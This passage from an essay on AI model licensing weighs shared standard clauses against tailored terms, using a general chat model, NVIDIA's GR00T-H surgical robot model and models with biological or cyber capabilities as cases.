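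Standard clauses make licenses easier to read and check, but they don't ensure that the terms are good or that anyone obeys them. Twenty developers could share a ban on heavy machinery that is easy to compare but wrong for all their robots. Making a license machine-readable doesn't make it safer if people ignore it. A tailored clause is worth the extra reading and checking when it prevents a harm, or permits a good use, that the shared wording would not.

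### A general chat model

A general chat model needs few tailored terms. Its license could use a common core that bans child exploitation, harassment, fraud, harmful deception, unlawful discrimination, invasions of privacy and helping people make weapons of mass destruction. Most developers already forbid some version of most of these, and people combine chat models so often that identical wording would save a lot of work.

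Terms on military use, political campaigning and medical advice should be optional modules. The medical advice module should have a standard exception for use supervised by a doctor, so that a clinic doesn't have to interpret a different exception for each model. Facts about a particular model, such as the languages it handles badly, belong in the model card. A developer who wants to add a custom clause should first be able to name the harm that the core and the modules don't cover.

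### A surgical robot model

A surgical robot model needs mostly tailored terms. NVIDIA's *GR00T-H* takes camera images, the robot's position and a written instruction, and outputs movements for the robot. NVIDIA trained it on about 600 hours of data from seven kinds of robot. Most of a standard core written for chatbots would be irrelevant to it, because it doesn't produce text and can't harass or deceive anyone. Including the core would still do little harm and would make the license easy to compare with others.

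The important restrictions on GR00T-H concern patients. According to its model card, the model is for research and development only and is "not intended for clinical deployment, patient care, or medical decision-making". The card for a newer version, *GR00T-H-N1.7*, lists NVIDIA's general Open Model License, which has no terms specific to surgery. As Klyman explains, a model card isn't an enforceable contract, so a use outside its stated scope isn't necessarily prohibited. NVIDIA has since announced that it will release future GR00T models under OpenMDW, which has no safety clauses, so limits like these may continue to appear only in the documentation.

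A standard supplement for surgical robots could ban use on patients until the relevant medical regulator approves the complete system, and require a qualified surgeon to supervise after that. Those terms would suit many companies' models. But each release would need its own list of the robots and procedures on which the developer has tested the model, and the supplement could refer to that list by version. The ban would mostly repeat the law in countries that regulate medical devices strictly, but it could matter more where regulation is weak.

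Tailored terms could also be loosened as evidence accumulates. The blog post *Behavioural use licensing won’t fix the negative impacts of AI* proposes testing powerful AI in controlled settings before wider release, somewhat as regulators do with medicines, and then writing licenses for specific applications and users. This would suit surgery, because a hospital could get permission to use a model for one procedure before anyone knew whether it was safe for others.

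### A model with strong biological or cyber capabilities

Licenses for models that could help someone make a pathogen or break into computer networks should use standard bans, because developers have little reason to word a ban on biological weapons or malware differently. The exceptions should also be standard, because vaccine researchers and security analysts need to know that a ban on misuse doesn't cover their work. Klyman cites research that found that none of seven major developers with use policies gave researchers a comprehensive exemption. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter about the problem.

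Tailored terms should cover who receives the model and what they must do with it. A developer might require a laboratory to keep the weights on a secured computer, report misuse and repeat certain safety tests after fine-tuning. The right tests depend on what the model can do. The safety card that Chae and colleagues propose has sections on medical content, legal and financial advice, self-harm and child safety, but none on biology, and it covers requests for malicious code in a single line. A model released under such terms would need a much more detailed supplement.

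No license wording would make it safe to release the weights of such a model publicly, because the people most likely to misuse it would ignore the terms. If the developer shares the weights at all, it should probably share them only with organizations that it has checked and that have signed a contract. Tailored terms work best in that setting because the developer knows who has agreed to them and, if the contract forbids passing the model on, there are no later recipients who have to read the terms or combine them with other licenses.
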